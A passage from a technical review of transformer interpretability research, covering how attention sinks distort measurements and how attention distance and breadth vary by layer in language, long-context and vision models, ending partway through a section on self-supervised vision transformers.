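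In 2023, Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few learned tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image. They suggested that registers collect information about the whole image. Models trained with registers had smoother attention maps. In the largest such model, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in one of the four registers and nowhere else. When they replaced the registers' vectors in every layer with averages over 10,000 images, image classification accuracy stayed at 87.0 percent. This suggests that the registers act as constants, at least for classification. Registers have no position on the image grid, so measures of spatial distance leave them out. A model with registers can therefore differ in measured range from one without them just because its sink has moved from the image to a register.

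Models that take both text and images can have sinks among both kinds of token. *Mind the Spike* (2026) found that the two can be linked. In its experiments, blocking attention from the image token with a massive activation to the text token with massive activations made the image token's activation disappear or shrink in 75 to 100 percent of images. Leaving out only the first text token still leaves the image sinks in a measurement.

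### Comparing the corrections

Here are the results of several corrections for the example head at position 1,000. The last row assumes that the first token's value vector is one-fiftieth as long as the previous token's.

| Correction | Mean distance | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 570 | Counts the sink as long-range attention |
| Drop the first token without rescaling | 0.43 | Makes an inactive head look local |
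| Drop the first token and rescale | 1 | Misses other sinks, may discard a real word |
| Drop all high-mass tokens and rescale | 1 | May discard content that many queries use |
| Weight by value length | 27 | May discount a small but important contribution |

Dropping the first token is easy but can miss sinks at other positions. LLaMA2-7B also has massive activations at the first period or line break, and Gu and colleagues moved the sink to the second token by randomizing the first two tokens of their training sequences. If a text has no special beginning token, dropping the first token can also remove a meaningful word, such as the name of the person the text is about.

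A rule based on total attention finds sinks elsewhere, but it needs a threshold. Su and colleagues describe one that counts a token as a sink if it receives more than, for example, 1,000 times the average. Each query's attention weights sum to 1, so tokens also receive an average of 1, and no token can pass this threshold in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. Oskin's much broader rule excludes the beginning token, the first 64 positions, line breaks and any token that gets more than 5 percent of all attention in the window. This catches more sinks, but it also removes the text farthest from late queries, including any instructions there that the model uses.

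Rescaling has a less obvious cost, because the weight on the sink shows how inactive a head is. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) makes this explicit. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, then

head output ≈ (1 − s) × Σⱼ ãⱼvⱼ

where s is the weight on the sink, ãⱼ are the rescaled weights on the other tokens, and vⱼ are their value vectors. Take one head with 98 percent on the sink and 2 percent on a token 500 back, and another with 10 percent on the sink and 90 percent on the previous token. After rescaling, their distances are 500 and 1, with an average of about 250. Weighting each head by its non-sink share gives about 12 tokens, which better reflects where the layer's remaining attention goes. But this average nearly hides a head that is rarely active and matters a great deal when it is. Reporting the sink share next to each head's rescaled distance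 preserves both pieces of information.

Value-length weighting avoids a cutoff by reducing the influence of tokens with short value vectors. It still gives the example head a measured range of 27 tokens instead of 1, because even a small remaining weight on a token 999 positions away increases the result substantially.

All these corrections treat the sink as uninformative. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that sinks encode structured, global information that affects what a model generates. But in a causal model that always starts with the same special token, that token's vector cannot depend on the text after it. The vector is the same for every input, so attending to it retrieves nothing about the particular text.

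## Attention range by layer in models of ordinary text passages

Vig and Belinkov found the longest attention distances in GPT-2's deepest layers, but studies of BERT from the same period found the broadest attention in the first layers. A 2026 census of Mistral-7B found almost no change with depth. As recently as September 2026, *Latest Exact Match Attention* cited Vig and Belinkov and two other papers for the view that lower layers of language models attend locally and that distance tends to grow with depth. Much of the conflict between these findings is only apparent, because the studies used different models, texts and measures, and treated attention sinks differently.

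### GPT-2 on single sentences

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. On 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, its mean attention distance was greatest in the deepest layers, but it was greater in layers 0 and 1 than in layers 2 to 4. Vig and Belinkov suggest that the higher values in layers 0 and 1 arise because many heads there have high entropy. On sentences of about 28 tokens, such heads can have a mean distance of about 7 tokens without favoring any particular token. Attention in layers 2 to 4 also agreed best with grammatical relations, which mostly link nearby words.

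The averages combine heads with very different ranges, even within the last layer. One head there attends from a comma to the place name just before it, usually one token back, as in "Amman, Jordan". Other heads have a much longer range, including one that attends from the end of a noun phrase to its main noun, which is eight words back in "prospects of Anglo-American assistance in another war with Germany". Vig and Belinkov think that both links help the model predict what comes next, which is a country after the comma and typically a verb after the noun phrase.

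The distances leave out the first token of each sentence, which received 57 percent of all attention. The first layers gave it little weight, so its average share in the other layers must have been above 57 percent, and the distances for those layers describe less than half of their attention on average. The distances would still rise with depth if the first token were included. It is about 13 positions back on average in sentences of this length, so including it would have raised the distances of the later layers and barely changed those of the first ones.

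### Broad first layers in BERT

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) measured the attention entropy of all 144 heads in BERT-base on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, attended so broadly that they typically gave no word more than 10 percent of their weight, so their output was roughly an average over the whole passage. But the lower layers also had very local heads. Of the nine heads in the model that gave more than half of their weight to the token directly before or after, six were in the first four layers.

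Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, measured the smallest number of tokens that together hold 90 percent of a query's attention weight. Like entropy, this count measures how widely a head spreads its attention, not how far away the tokens are. In the first layer of BERT, most heads needed more than half of the passage, or over 256 tokens in a 512-token passage. Many heads in layers 6 to 8 needed at most 16 tokens, a thirty-second of the passage. Higher layers often fell in between, at 16 to 64 tokens. Ramsauer and colleagues also trained a smaller BERT, in which many middle-layer heads became narrow after 9,000 to 10,000 training steps, at about the same time as a large drop in the model's error.

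Sinks may account for some of the narrowness in the middle layers. BERT's input contained two separator tokens, one after each of the two paragraphs in a passage. Clark and colleagues found that over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 went to these separators, compared with about 1/64 if attention were even. They estimated that changing this weight would hardly affect BERT's predictions. A head that gives 90 percent of its weight to the two separators has a count of at most 2, wherever the rest goes.

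Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, counted attention to separators, the start token, commas and periods separately. They sorted the 384 heads of the larger, 24-layer BERT into four groups by how their remaining attention was spread over distance. About 26 percent of the heads, mainly in the first layers, had much long-range attention and little attention to the special tokens. Another 26 percent were local and appeared at almost every depth.

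BERT's broad early attention is therefore not just a sink effect. The evidence that attention is narrow in the middle layers is less clear. The largest of the four groups, with 34 percent of the heads, attended both over long distances and to special tokens, and it was most common in the middle layers. This model was larger than the one Ramsauer and colleagues analyzed and had extra training to answer questions, but Guan and colleagues found a similar distribution of groups without that training.

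### Comparing outputs instead of weights

In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) applied a different measure to a 12-layer BERT. For every pair of positions in a 128-token passage, they took the dot product of a head's output vectors at those positions. They then recorded how far apart the positions in the most similar pairs were. In layer 1, they were almost any distance apart. In layer 6, nearly all were very close together, and in layer 11 the distances were slightly longer.

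The result for layer 1 fits the earlier studies. If a head averages over the whole passage, it produces nearly the same vector at every position, so its outputs are similar at any distance. In later layers, the connection between output similarity and attention range is looser. Long-range attention can make the outputs of neighboring tokens similar, as when tokens 5 and 6 both attend to token 100.

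In layer 11, the average distance between similar outputs was below 50 tokens for every head except one. This alone does not show a preference for short range, because two randomly chosen tokens in a 128-token passage are about 43 tokens apart on average. Similar pairs also tended to fall within the same sentence, which is better evidence of one.

### A nearly flat profile in Mistral-7B

Oskin's census, published in November 2026, covers all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. The model read 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Sinks received 60 percent of all attention. Their share was 84 percent in layer 2 but only 35 to 39 percent in layers 0 and 13. The rest of the attention went to much the same places in every group of layers:

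| Where non-sink attention goes | Average over all heads | Range across layer groups |
|---|---|---|
| The token itself and the 64 tokens before it | 52.5% | 48–57% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% | 18–19% |
| Function words and similar tokens 65 or more back | 17.3% | 13–22% |
| Repeated words, sentence starts, numbers, brackets and quotation marks | 11.7% | |

Without the correction for sinks, layer 2 would look much less local than layer 13. If half of the non-sink attention in each layer stays within 64 tokens, that half makes up 8 percent of all attention in layer 2 and over 30 percent in layer 13.

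However, the categories are wide enough to hide a gradient. If a layer's far attention moved from 100 to 1,500 tokens back, its share of far attention would stay the same. The layer comparison also would not show changes within the nearest 64 tokens, where nearly all of GPT-2's measured gradient lies. Even the GPT-2 head with the longest range averaged only 14.2 tokens. So the two studies do not contradict each other. GPT-2's deeper layers reached further within a sentence, while Mistral's layers divided their attention between near and far text in similar proportions.

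The same applies to Zeris's wavelet analysis from June 2026, which covers six-layer models that read Shakespeare one character at a time, in passages of 256 characters. It compares the attention around each query with short waves, called wavelets, of different lengths to find the scales at which the attention varies. In the first two layers, most of the variation was at scales of up to 7 characters. In the last two, it shifted towards scales of 20 characters or more, with much of it at 30 to 50. An English token in a model like Mistral averages roughly four characters, so even 50 characters is only about 12 tokens, and the whole progression would fit in the first row of the table.

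Wavelet scale is also an imperfect measure of distance because it depends on how quickly attention changes away from the query. A smooth pattern can therefore register as coarser than a jagged one with the same mean distance. Zeris averaged the eight heads of each layer before the analysis, so a few broad heads could be responsible for the shift.

The paper also identifies pairs of positions whose attention patterns, at a scale of 15 characters, keep the same relation across documents. In one model, these pairs were spread widely over the passage in the first layer but were mostly close together in the last, even though the attention patterns became coarser with depth.

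### Joining word pieces in early layers

Early layers contain broad heads but can also do local work. Several studies of models that predict the next token have found these layers performing a specific local task.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes that the first layers combine neighboring tokens into whole words and names. If so, early heads should attend more to nearby tokens than later heads do. In models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, the share of attention on the previous five tokens was highest in the early layers.

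Lad and colleagues do not report removing sinks, though, so larger sink shares in the later layers could account for some of this decline.

Comparing different words in the same layer gives better evidence. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) studied words split into two tokens. Attention from the second token to the first was high in the first two or three layers, then fell by up to about 90 percent. For single-token words, attention to the preceding token had a much lower early peak but was higher in later layers than for split words. An attention sink that took the same share from both kinds of word would lower both values without changing which was higher.

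*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traced how twelve language models join the pieces of a word. In layer 1, a small subset of heads carries a weak signal from the preceding token to the word's last piece, and the feed-forward network combines the signal with that piece. Most of the joining happens in the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers, with the depth depending on how the model encodes position and not on its size. Thirty percent is the first three or four layers of a 12-layer model but the first nine or ten of a 32-layer model, so comparing "layer 4" across models can be misleading.

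Only a few heads do this, so it does not conflict with Oskin's nearly flat averages. The same is true of long-range reading. Oskin selected 16 retrieval heads, which copy from earlier occurrences of the current word. Selecting them separately on each half of the novels gave 13 of the same heads, all in layers 15 to 22. Specialized heads can therefore be concentrated at certain depths while the overall mix of near and far attention stays almost constant.

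### Sources of the disagreement

| Study | Model | Text | Measure | Sinks | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and Belinkov | GPT-2, 12 layers | Sentences, 27.7 tokens on average | Mean distance | First token removed | Falls after layer 1, then rises |
| Clark and colleagues | BERT, 12 layers | Up to 128 tokens | Entropy | Included | Broadest heads mostly early |
| Ramsauer and colleagues | BERT, 12 layers | Up to 512 tokens | Tokens holding 90% of weight | Included | Broad, narrow, then medium |
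| Guan and colleagues | BERT, 24 layers | Question-answering passages | Weight by distance | Special tokens counted separately | Long-range heads early, local heads throughout |
| Halevi and colleagues | BERT, 12 layers | 128 tokens | Distance between similar outputs | No separate treatment | Any distance, very short, then slightly longer |
| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi | Random passages from a large collection | Share on previous five tokens | No separate treatment | Highest early |
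| Oskin | Mistral-7B, 32 layers | 2,048 tokens | Share by distance band | Broad set removed | Nearly flat |
| Zeris | Character models, 6 layers | 256 characters | Wavelet scale | No separate treatment | Coarser |

Part of the contrast between GPT-2 and BERT comes from whether breadth or distance is measured. The two measures can correctly show opposite trends, because if a model's attention becomes both more selective and more distant with depth, entropy falls while mean distance rises.

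Entropy is also very sensitive to sinks. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 100 tokens, its entropy corresponds to 100 tokens. If it moves 84 percent of its weight to a sink and spreads the rest evenly over the same 100 tokens, its entropy drops to that of an even spread over about 3 tokens. The head then looks highly selective, even though its non-sink attention is as broad as before.

This makes it hard to interpret the layer profiles in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, which measured entropy with no reported correction for sinks. The models, which all predict the next token, were run on Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens. In OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, entropy fell steadily from the equivalent of an even spread over 50 tokens in layer 1 to about 2 in layer 23. In Llama-3.2-1B, it followed a W-shaped curve, with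 about 2.5 tokens in layer 3 and 9.5 in layer 8. The difference could come from what the heads learned to select or from how much weight each layer puts on the first token.

A sink can have a large effect on measurements of attention at a fixed distance. In the paper's measurements of Llama-3.2-1B, average attention to the token exactly 100 positions back was 3.7 times as high as attention to the token 5 back. Because of how the study sampled positions, the token 100 back coincided with the beginning of the text, so the paper excluded that distance from its analysis.

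GPT-2 and BERT also have different training objectives. GPT-2 predicts the next token from earlier ones, so attention to distant words in its last layers can help narrow down the continuation. BERT fills in hidden words from the context on both sides. It was also trained to predict whether the second half of its input followed the first in the original text, using the vector of the start token. Clark and colleagues found that this token attends very broadly in the last layer, with an entropy equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens, and they attribute this to the second task. Their explanation doesn't account for the broad attention in BERT's first layers.

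None of these studies trained the same architecture on the same text with different objectives, so we can only guess how much the objective contributes. Newer models that fill in hidden words also have some heads that attend mostly to nearby positions and others that attend mostly to distant ones. In one such model, Jeon and Ham found large differences in mean attention distance between heads.

### Which shape recurs

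In both GPT-2 and BERT, attention range drops after the first layer or two. Their first layers combine heads that average over much of the text with heads that attend to an adjacent token or to the token itself. GPT-2's mean attention distance then rises to its highest values in the deepest layers, while BERT's later layers widen only moderately by most measures. Three of the four BERT studies analyzed the 12-layer version, so this pattern has less support than one would expect from the number of papers.

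In newer models, the more consistent finding is the location of a few long-range heads, which are just past the middle of Mistral-7B. *Latest Exact Match Attention* found a similar pattern in its own 834-million-parameter model on 16,384-token windows. Most heads read from short distances, and the later layers had more long-range heads. Heads in this model have the option of reading nothing, so attention sinks are a less likely cause of the pattern.

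The evidence conflicts on BERT's middle layers, which look narrow or short-range in the 12-layer model but contain many long-range heads in the 24-layer one. Separators, model size and the choice of measure could each explain the difference. It is also unclear whether Mistral-7B lacks GPT-2's gradient or whether Oskin's distance bands are too wide to show it. Measuring mean attention distance in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B on the same sentences and long passages, with the same sinks removed, would answer this.

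## Attention range by layer when input sequences are long

Most of the passages in these studies were short by current standards, at 2,048 tokens or fewer. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the tool descriptions alone take nearly 64,000 tokens and a whole input can approach 128,000. Inputs of this size leave far more room for attention range to grow with depth. Models that process them have some heads with a very long range, few of them in the early layers. But most heads stay local even in the later layers, and it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from training on long inputs.

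### Learned attention spans

An early result came from Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, who let a model learn how far back each head could attend. Their transformers predicted text one character at a time. Each head had an adjustable number z, which set a mask for tokens x characters back:

m(x) = min(max((R + z − x) / R, 0), 1)

The softmax multiplies each exponentiated score by this mask, which falls from 1 to 0 over R = 32 characters, before dividing by the total. For a head with z = 100, the mask leaves the scores of the last 100 characters unchanged, halves the exponentiated score of a character 116 back, and excludes anything 132 or more back. Every z started at 0, and training minimized the usual prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of all the z values.

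In a 12-layer model with a limit of 4,096 characters, the lowest five layers ended at the minimum span of 32 characters, or about eight tokens in a typical language model. A few heads in higher layers had spans of several thousand characters. Spans were generally longer in higher layers, but the increase from layer to layer was uneven.

Short spans were the default in this experiment, so the lower layers might have stayed short for reasons unrelated to the text. The penalty for longer spans was small. In this model, a span of 4,000 characters in one head added 2×10⁻⁶ × 4,000 / 8 = 0.001 to a loss of around 0.7 per character. The short starting span probably mattered more. Training changes z in small steps, depending on whether a slightly larger value would improve the predictions, and a slightly larger value only affects characters on the 32-character slope of the mask. With z at 0, a useful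 character 2,000 back has no effect on z. A head can reach it only if the characters in between make each small extension worthwhile.

The penalty also discourages heads that spread their weight evenly over the whole context, which are common in the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT. Sukhbaatar and colleagues show one such head in a standard transformer. The penalty applies to the head's full span even if averaging over a shorter stretch would work nearly as well. The spans at the bottom of the model may therefore be uniformly short because the lower layers can do without longer ones, and an ordinary transformer might still have broad heads there.

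Short spans were enough for good predictions. With spans limited to 8,192 characters, a 12-layer model had an average span of 314 and an error of 1.11 bits per character. An earlier 12-layer model with a fixed span of 512 had an error of 1.18. This supports a version of the function claim, that only a few heads need a long range. It is weaker evidence about attention weights, because the span is an upper limit. A head with a span of 3,000 can still put nearly all its weight on the last 50 characters.

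### Image bytes as a long sequence

*Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (Child, Gray and colleagues, 2019) examined the attention patterns of a 128-layer model with no limit on attention span. The model generated 32-by-32-pixel photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, one byte at a time. Each pixel has three color bytes, so each image is 3,072 tokens long.

Many early layers attended to nearby pixels, much like a convolution. Of layers 19 and 20, one attended along the current row and the other along the current column. Several layers attended across the whole image in patterns that depended on its content. Attention in typical layers from 64 to 128 was very sparse, with positions becoming active only for specific inputs.

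Child and colleagues based this description on visual inspection and did not calculate distances. It supports the part of the claim about local attention, since many early layers were local. For the second half of the network, it describes how concentrated the attention was but not how far it reached. Distance also depends on how the data are laid out, as the row and column layers show. The pixel directly above the current one is an immediate neighbor in the image but 96 positions back in the byte sequence, so a layer that attends up a column has a long range in the sequence but possibly a short one in the image.

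### Retrieval heads

According to *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Wu and colleagues later discovered and named retrieval heads in large language models. These heads copy from earlier occurrences of a word, however far back they are, and the team found that they make up less than 5 percent of all heads. Researchers usually find them by hiding a short fact, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and asking the model about it.

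Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, used a simpler test on two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 48-layer model from Alibaba. They placed the same passage at the beginning and the end of a long document and added up each head's attention weight from the second copy to the first. Most of the 1,536 heads scored low. Almost all the high-scoring heads were in the second half of the model, and a head's score changed little from one document to another.

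The first copy is near the start of the text, where attention sinks usually are, so they could in principle have inflated these scores. If they had, most heads would probably have scored high, because sinks are common across heads.

Other studies of the Qwen3 family select heads in different ways and also find them outside the early layers:

| Study | Model | Basis for selecting heads | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
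| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 48 layers | Weight from a repeated passage to its first copy | Almost all in the latter half |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 36 layers | Weight from a question to the relevant text | Layers 17–20 |
| *HydraHead* | Qwen3-1.7B, 28 layers | Effect on long-context performance | Clearest cases in layers 19–27 |

These results do not show that attention range rises steadily with depth. In Qwen3-8B, the selected heads are in layers around the middle, and the last 15 or so layers have none. Oskin's retrieval heads in Mistral-7B were also just past the middle. The selection methods count only heads that find specific content, so a head that spreads its weight thinly over a distant chapter could have a very long range and still score low.

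Even in layers with retrieval heads, only some of the heads become long-range. Zhou and colleagues treated the 210 highest-scoring heads as retrieval heads. Even if all of them were in the last 24 layers, they would make up only 27 percent of the heads there. *HydraHead* (2026) found the same mixture in the smaller model. Each of the nine layers from 19 to 27 contained both heads that mattered for long-context performance (a measured drop of at least 0.01) and heads that the paper classes as replaceable (a drop below 0.005).

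In Zhou and colleagues' modified model, which performed about as well as the original after brief retraining, the heads they call local could attend to the first four tokens and the latest 8,192. That window is four times as long as the whole passages in Oskin's census, so the two studies use "local" for very different distances.

Retrieval heads seem to form mostly in the original training on text. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-VL-8B, a version that also takes images. Of the 58 heads with the highest text-retrieval scores in the image version, 46 were already in the top group of the text-only model. They also studied Google's Gemma 3, where the depth of these heads is partly a design decision because some layers can attend only within a window. They therefore left those layers out.

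Zhou and colleagues suggest that retrieval heads appear in later layers because early layers are still computing each token's meaning in context, while later layers have more stable vectors to match. That fits the two-step mechanism of induction heads, in which an earlier layer must first mark each token with its predecessor. But this mechanism needs only two layers, so it can't explain why retrieval heads would be missing from most of the first 24 layers.

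### One token per head

The range of an ordinary attention head is hard to summarize because the head mixes many tokens. In the model from *Latest Exact Match Attention*, each head turns its queries and keys into 64-bit codes and attends only to the most recent earlier token whose key code is identical to the query code. Each successful match therefore has a single distance. As the previous section noted, most heads in the largest model attend over short distances, and the later layers contain more long-range heads.

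The matching rule may explain this. Suppose each earlier token has the same probability p of matching, independently of the others. The average distance to the most recent match is then 1/p. A head whose query matches half of all tokens reads from 2 tokens back on average, and one whose query matches one token in a thousand reads from 1,000 back. In this model, a long-range head may be one that matches something rare. Range could then increase with depth because later layers use more specific queries, without any preference for distant text. The paper does not test this, but comparing how often each head's key codes occur would be an easy check.

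In an ordinary transformer, a head's range could also depend on the text. For example, a head that matches a rare name has a long range if the name appears once per chapter and a short range if it appears in every sentence.

### Broad attention and distant attention

PyramidKV, a method for reducing the memory that long inputs require, builds on a report that attention is broad in the lower layers and increasingly narrow higher up. This seems to contradict the retrieval-head studies, which describe the higher layers as the ones that attend far back.

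As with GPT-2 and BERT, both descriptions can be correct, because one describes breadth and the other distance. For example, a head in a low layer might spread its weight evenly over the latest 2,000 tokens, while one in a high layer might divide its weight among 20 tokens about 50,000 positions back.

Long-range heads also differ greatly in how widely they spread their attention. Zhou and colleagues counted how many tokens it took to cover 90 percent of the weight in three of their retrieval heads:

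| Retrieval head | 32K tokens of input | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, head 19 | 4,540 | 10,468 | 9,858 |
| Layer 24, head 25 | 13,836 | 24,621 | 39,614 |
| Layer 43, head 31 | 55 | 21 | 42 |

At 64K, the head in layer 24 needed more than a thousand times as many tokens as the one in layer 43. The paper chose these heads to illustrate the variety, so they aren't evidence of the average trend. They do show that a long-range head can be very narrow or very broad. The head in layer 2 is an exception to the rule that retrieval heads come late.

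How widely a head attends also depends on the query. One retrieval head needed about 8,000 tokens to cover 90 percent of its attention weight when the query was the word "Galápagos" in a long passage, but only two tokens to cover 96.6 percent when the query was a question about a hidden fact.

Sinks can also produce this combination, since extra weight on the first token narrows a head's attention while increasing its raw distance.

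### Global slots by design

*HiCI* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that long-range attention increases with depth in a modified LLaMA-2-7B with built-in long-range connections. The model splits a long text into segments, and tokens attend directly only to tokens in their own segment. At every layer, the model also computes eight summary vectors for each segment and four "global slots" that summarize all the segments. Every token can attend to the global slots.

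In the first eight of the 32 layers, the global slots received between 1 and 8 percent of the attention, depending on the setup. In the last eight, they received between 6 and 26 percent, 3.3 to 4.9 times their share in the first eight layers of the same setup. With segments of 1,024 tokens, they received 40.4 percent in the final layer. Attention spread evenly over all 1,036 available keys would have given them 0.39 percent.

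Zeng and colleagues did not directly train the model to produce this increase, so it is a learned tendency. But the design limited what the model could learn, because within a layer it can access other segments only through the slots. The slots have no position in the text, so the result describes the weight given to a summary, not attention distance.

Two other features could attract weight to the slots. They come first in each segment's list of keys, and the original LLaMA-2-7B puts a lot of weight on the first token in all but its first two layers. The slots may have taken over part of this role as a sink. They also summarize segments that come later in the text, which gives the model information that a causal mask would normally hide. Zeng and colleagues tested a version whose slots summarized only the current and earlier segments, and it predicted text almost as well. However, they tested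 it using ordinary full attention without the slots, so the result doesn't show how much weight the changed slots would have received.

Removing the global slots during training made the model's predictions worse, raising perplexity at 4,000 tokens from 7.01 to 7.25. Zeng and colleagues again measured this with full attention, so the comparison shows that training with slots helps, but not what information the deeper layers get from them.

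### Longer inputs for the same model

A trained model's attention range can differ on longer inputs, even with the same weights. Li and colleagues tested this by looking for retrieval heads in the same models at several input lengths. For each head, they measured the attention from the question to the relevant text or image, subtracted the attention the head gave when "N/A" replaced the question, and kept the top 5 percent of heads.

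On average across six models, 71 percent of the text-retrieval heads selected at 8,000 tokens were also selected at 128,000. For image retrieval, in which the model had to find a small picture inside a larger one, the overlap was 60 percent. In Qwen3-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, the image-retrieval heads selected only at 8,000 tokens had a mean layer of 33.1, compared with 52.4 for those selected only at 128,000.

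This is some of the clearest evidence that models draw on later layers for long inputs, but it comes from one model and from the task where the heads selected at the two lengths overlap least. It also leaves out the heads selected at both lengths, which contribute much of the retrieval performance. When Li and colleagues disabled the heads selected at 8,000 tokens, image retrieval failed completely at 100,000 tokens and more.

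Retrieval from longer inputs may need vectors that more layers have processed. A longer input increases both the distance to the relevant picture and the number of distracting items, and either could favor later layers. Li and colleagues placed the relevant picture at six positions in each input. Comparing retrieval of a picture near the end of a 128,000-token input with retrieval of one near the beginning would help separate the two explanations.

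Longer inputs also dilute attention. Suppose one relevant token has a scaled score 8 points higher than every other token, and all the others have equal scores. With n tokens, its attention weight is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + n − 1)

Suppose a head gives one relevant token a score 8 higher than every other token, and the others all score the same. After the softmax, the relevant token receives 42 percent of the attention when the input has 4,096 tokens and 8 percent when it has 32,768. If that token is always 1,000 positions back and the query is at the end of the text, the head's mean attention distance rises from about 1,600 to about 15,100 tokens. The head would look much more global in a plot of mean distance, although its scores have not changed and it has become worse at picking out the relevant token.

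Ye and colleagues observed this kind of dilution in Qwen3-8B. The model received a long list of connections between points and had to follow a path through them, one connection at a time. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the accuracy of single steps fell from over 90 percent to about 20 percent. At most steps, the correct connection was still among the 5 percent that received the most attention from the retrieval heads, but the weight on it fell sharply, so it made up a smaller share of the heads' output.

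Changing the input length in a test does not always change how many tokens a head can attend to. Zeng and colleagues halved the input from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens, and the share of attention on the global slots changed by less than one percentage point in most layers. With segments of 2,048 tokens, though, each query had 2,060 keys available at both lengths, because halving the input reduced only the number of segments.

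### Does long training cause the gradient?

Researchers can't measure the effect of training length simply by giving longer texts to a model trained on short ones. *Latest Exact Match Attention* includes an ordinary transformer with 834 million parameters, trained on 2,048-token sequences. On sequences of 16,384 tokens, its perplexity rose from about 12 to about 850, so attention maps from that test would show a model that had stopped working. After further training on a billion tokens at the longer length, its perplexity returned to about 12.

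The exact-match model of the same size did not have this problem. Its perplexity stayed at about 14 on the longer sequences, so its distance profile comes from a working model. The profile shows that some long-range attention does not require long training sequences, because the model never trained on more than 2,048 tokens at a time and its later layers still contained more long-range heads on inputs eight times as long.

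Comparing a model before and after long-context training avoids the problem of broken attention maps, but the training usually changes more than the input length. *ACC* makes this comparison for a model further trained on long records of AI agents at work. For each of two tests, it examines the three layers whose attention changed most: layers 30, 36 and 42 in one test, and 15, 17 and 45 in the other. The changes were therefore not confined to the last layers. But the training material was new as well as long, and three layers chosen for their large changes can't show how the profile of the whole model changed.

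When Sukhbaatar and colleagues raised the maximum span, the average span grew much more slowly than the limit. The average was 123 characters in a model with a limit of 1,024 and 314 in a 12-layer model with a limit of 8,192. The researchers also trained the second model for longer and reduced its length penalty to a quarter, because its spans otherwise stopped growing at about 4,000. These averages cover all layers, so they do not show whether span rises more steeply with depth when the limit is higher.

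None of these studies varies only the length of training sequences and then measures attention range in each layer. An experiment could do this by cutting the same documents into pieces of 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, training an identical model on each length with the same total amount of text, and comparing the models on the same 2,000-token passages. All the models could process passages of that length, so differences in range would come from training and not from the test passages.

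Barbero and colleagues varied the length of training sequences and found that attention sinks were much more common after training on longer ones. Longer training sequences could therefore increase the raw attention distance of many heads even if the rest of their attention stayed as local as before.

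## Attention range by layer in image and speech models

Two 2026 studies of images come closer to isolating the effect of training than the studies of long text, which could not separate it from other differences between models. Each image study trains the same architecture on the same pictures in several ways and measures attention layer by layer. Changing only the training created a local-to-global gradient, moved it to other layers, or replaced it with a repeating cycle. In speech recognition, attention can become more local with depth.

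### Local heads in the first vision transformers

Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran 128 images through a vision transformer and computed the mean attention distance of all 16 heads in every layer. In the lower layers, some heads attended to much of the image and others only to small regions at or near the query patch. The clearest change with depth was that these local heads disappeared. Attention distance increased, and in the second half of the network most heads attended widely.

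The images were 224 pixels wide. Attention spread evenly over an image of that size has a mean distance of about 116 pixels, so a head in a late layer whose mean distance is close to that may just be averaging over the image.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also found that very local heads were less pronounced in hybrid models, in which a convolutional network processes the image before the transformer does. They suggest that these heads do a similar job to early convolutional layers, which would explain why a model that already has those layers needs fewer such heads.

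Raghu and colleagues repeated the measurement on 5,000 images with two large models, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 (the number is the patch width in pixels). Both were trained on JFT-300M, Google's in-house collection of about 300 million labeled images. The models' two lowest layers had both local and global heads, and their two highest had only global ones. Versions trained only on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images, had no local heads in their lowest layers. But ViT-B/32, a smaller model with coarser patches, learned some local heads from ImageNet alone.

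Because the large models also performed much worse without the extra data, Raghu and colleagues suggest that using local information early may be important for strong performance. The accuracy figures from Dosovitskiy and colleagues support this only in part. With ImageNet alone, ViT-L/16 reached 76.5 percent and ViT-B/32 reached 73.4 percent, so ViT-L/16 did better despite lacking early local heads. The two models also differ in size and patch width, so the comparison shows that other things can matter more than local heads, not that local heads are useless. With JFT-300M, ViT-L/16 rose to 87.1 percent and ViT-B/32 to 80.7 percent.

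Raghu and colleagues also tested what the local heads compute, which attention weights alone cannot show. They took groups of heads from the first layer, ranging from the most local to the most global, and compared their outputs with the lower layers of a convolutional network. The similarity fell steadily as the heads' mean attention distance rose, so the local heads seem to compute something like early convolutional features.

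### Self-supervised models and the middle layers

The models discussed so far learned from labeled pictures. Self-supervised models learn without labels, through methods such as contrastive learning and masked image modelling. In contrastive learning, a model learns to produce similar vectors for two altered versions of one picture and different vectors for different pictures. In masked image modelling, a model learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. Park and colleagues compared these two methods in 2023, and Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues cite that work as evidence that attention develops differently across layers depending on the training objective.

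Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues published a newer comparison in October 2026. They trained 24-layer vision transformers on ImageNet in two ways. A masked autoencoder (MAE) receives a quarter of the patches and reconstructs the pixels of the rest. DINOv3 uses self-distillation, in which a "student" network is given various crops of a picture and learns to match the output of a "teacher", whose weights are a running average of the student's.

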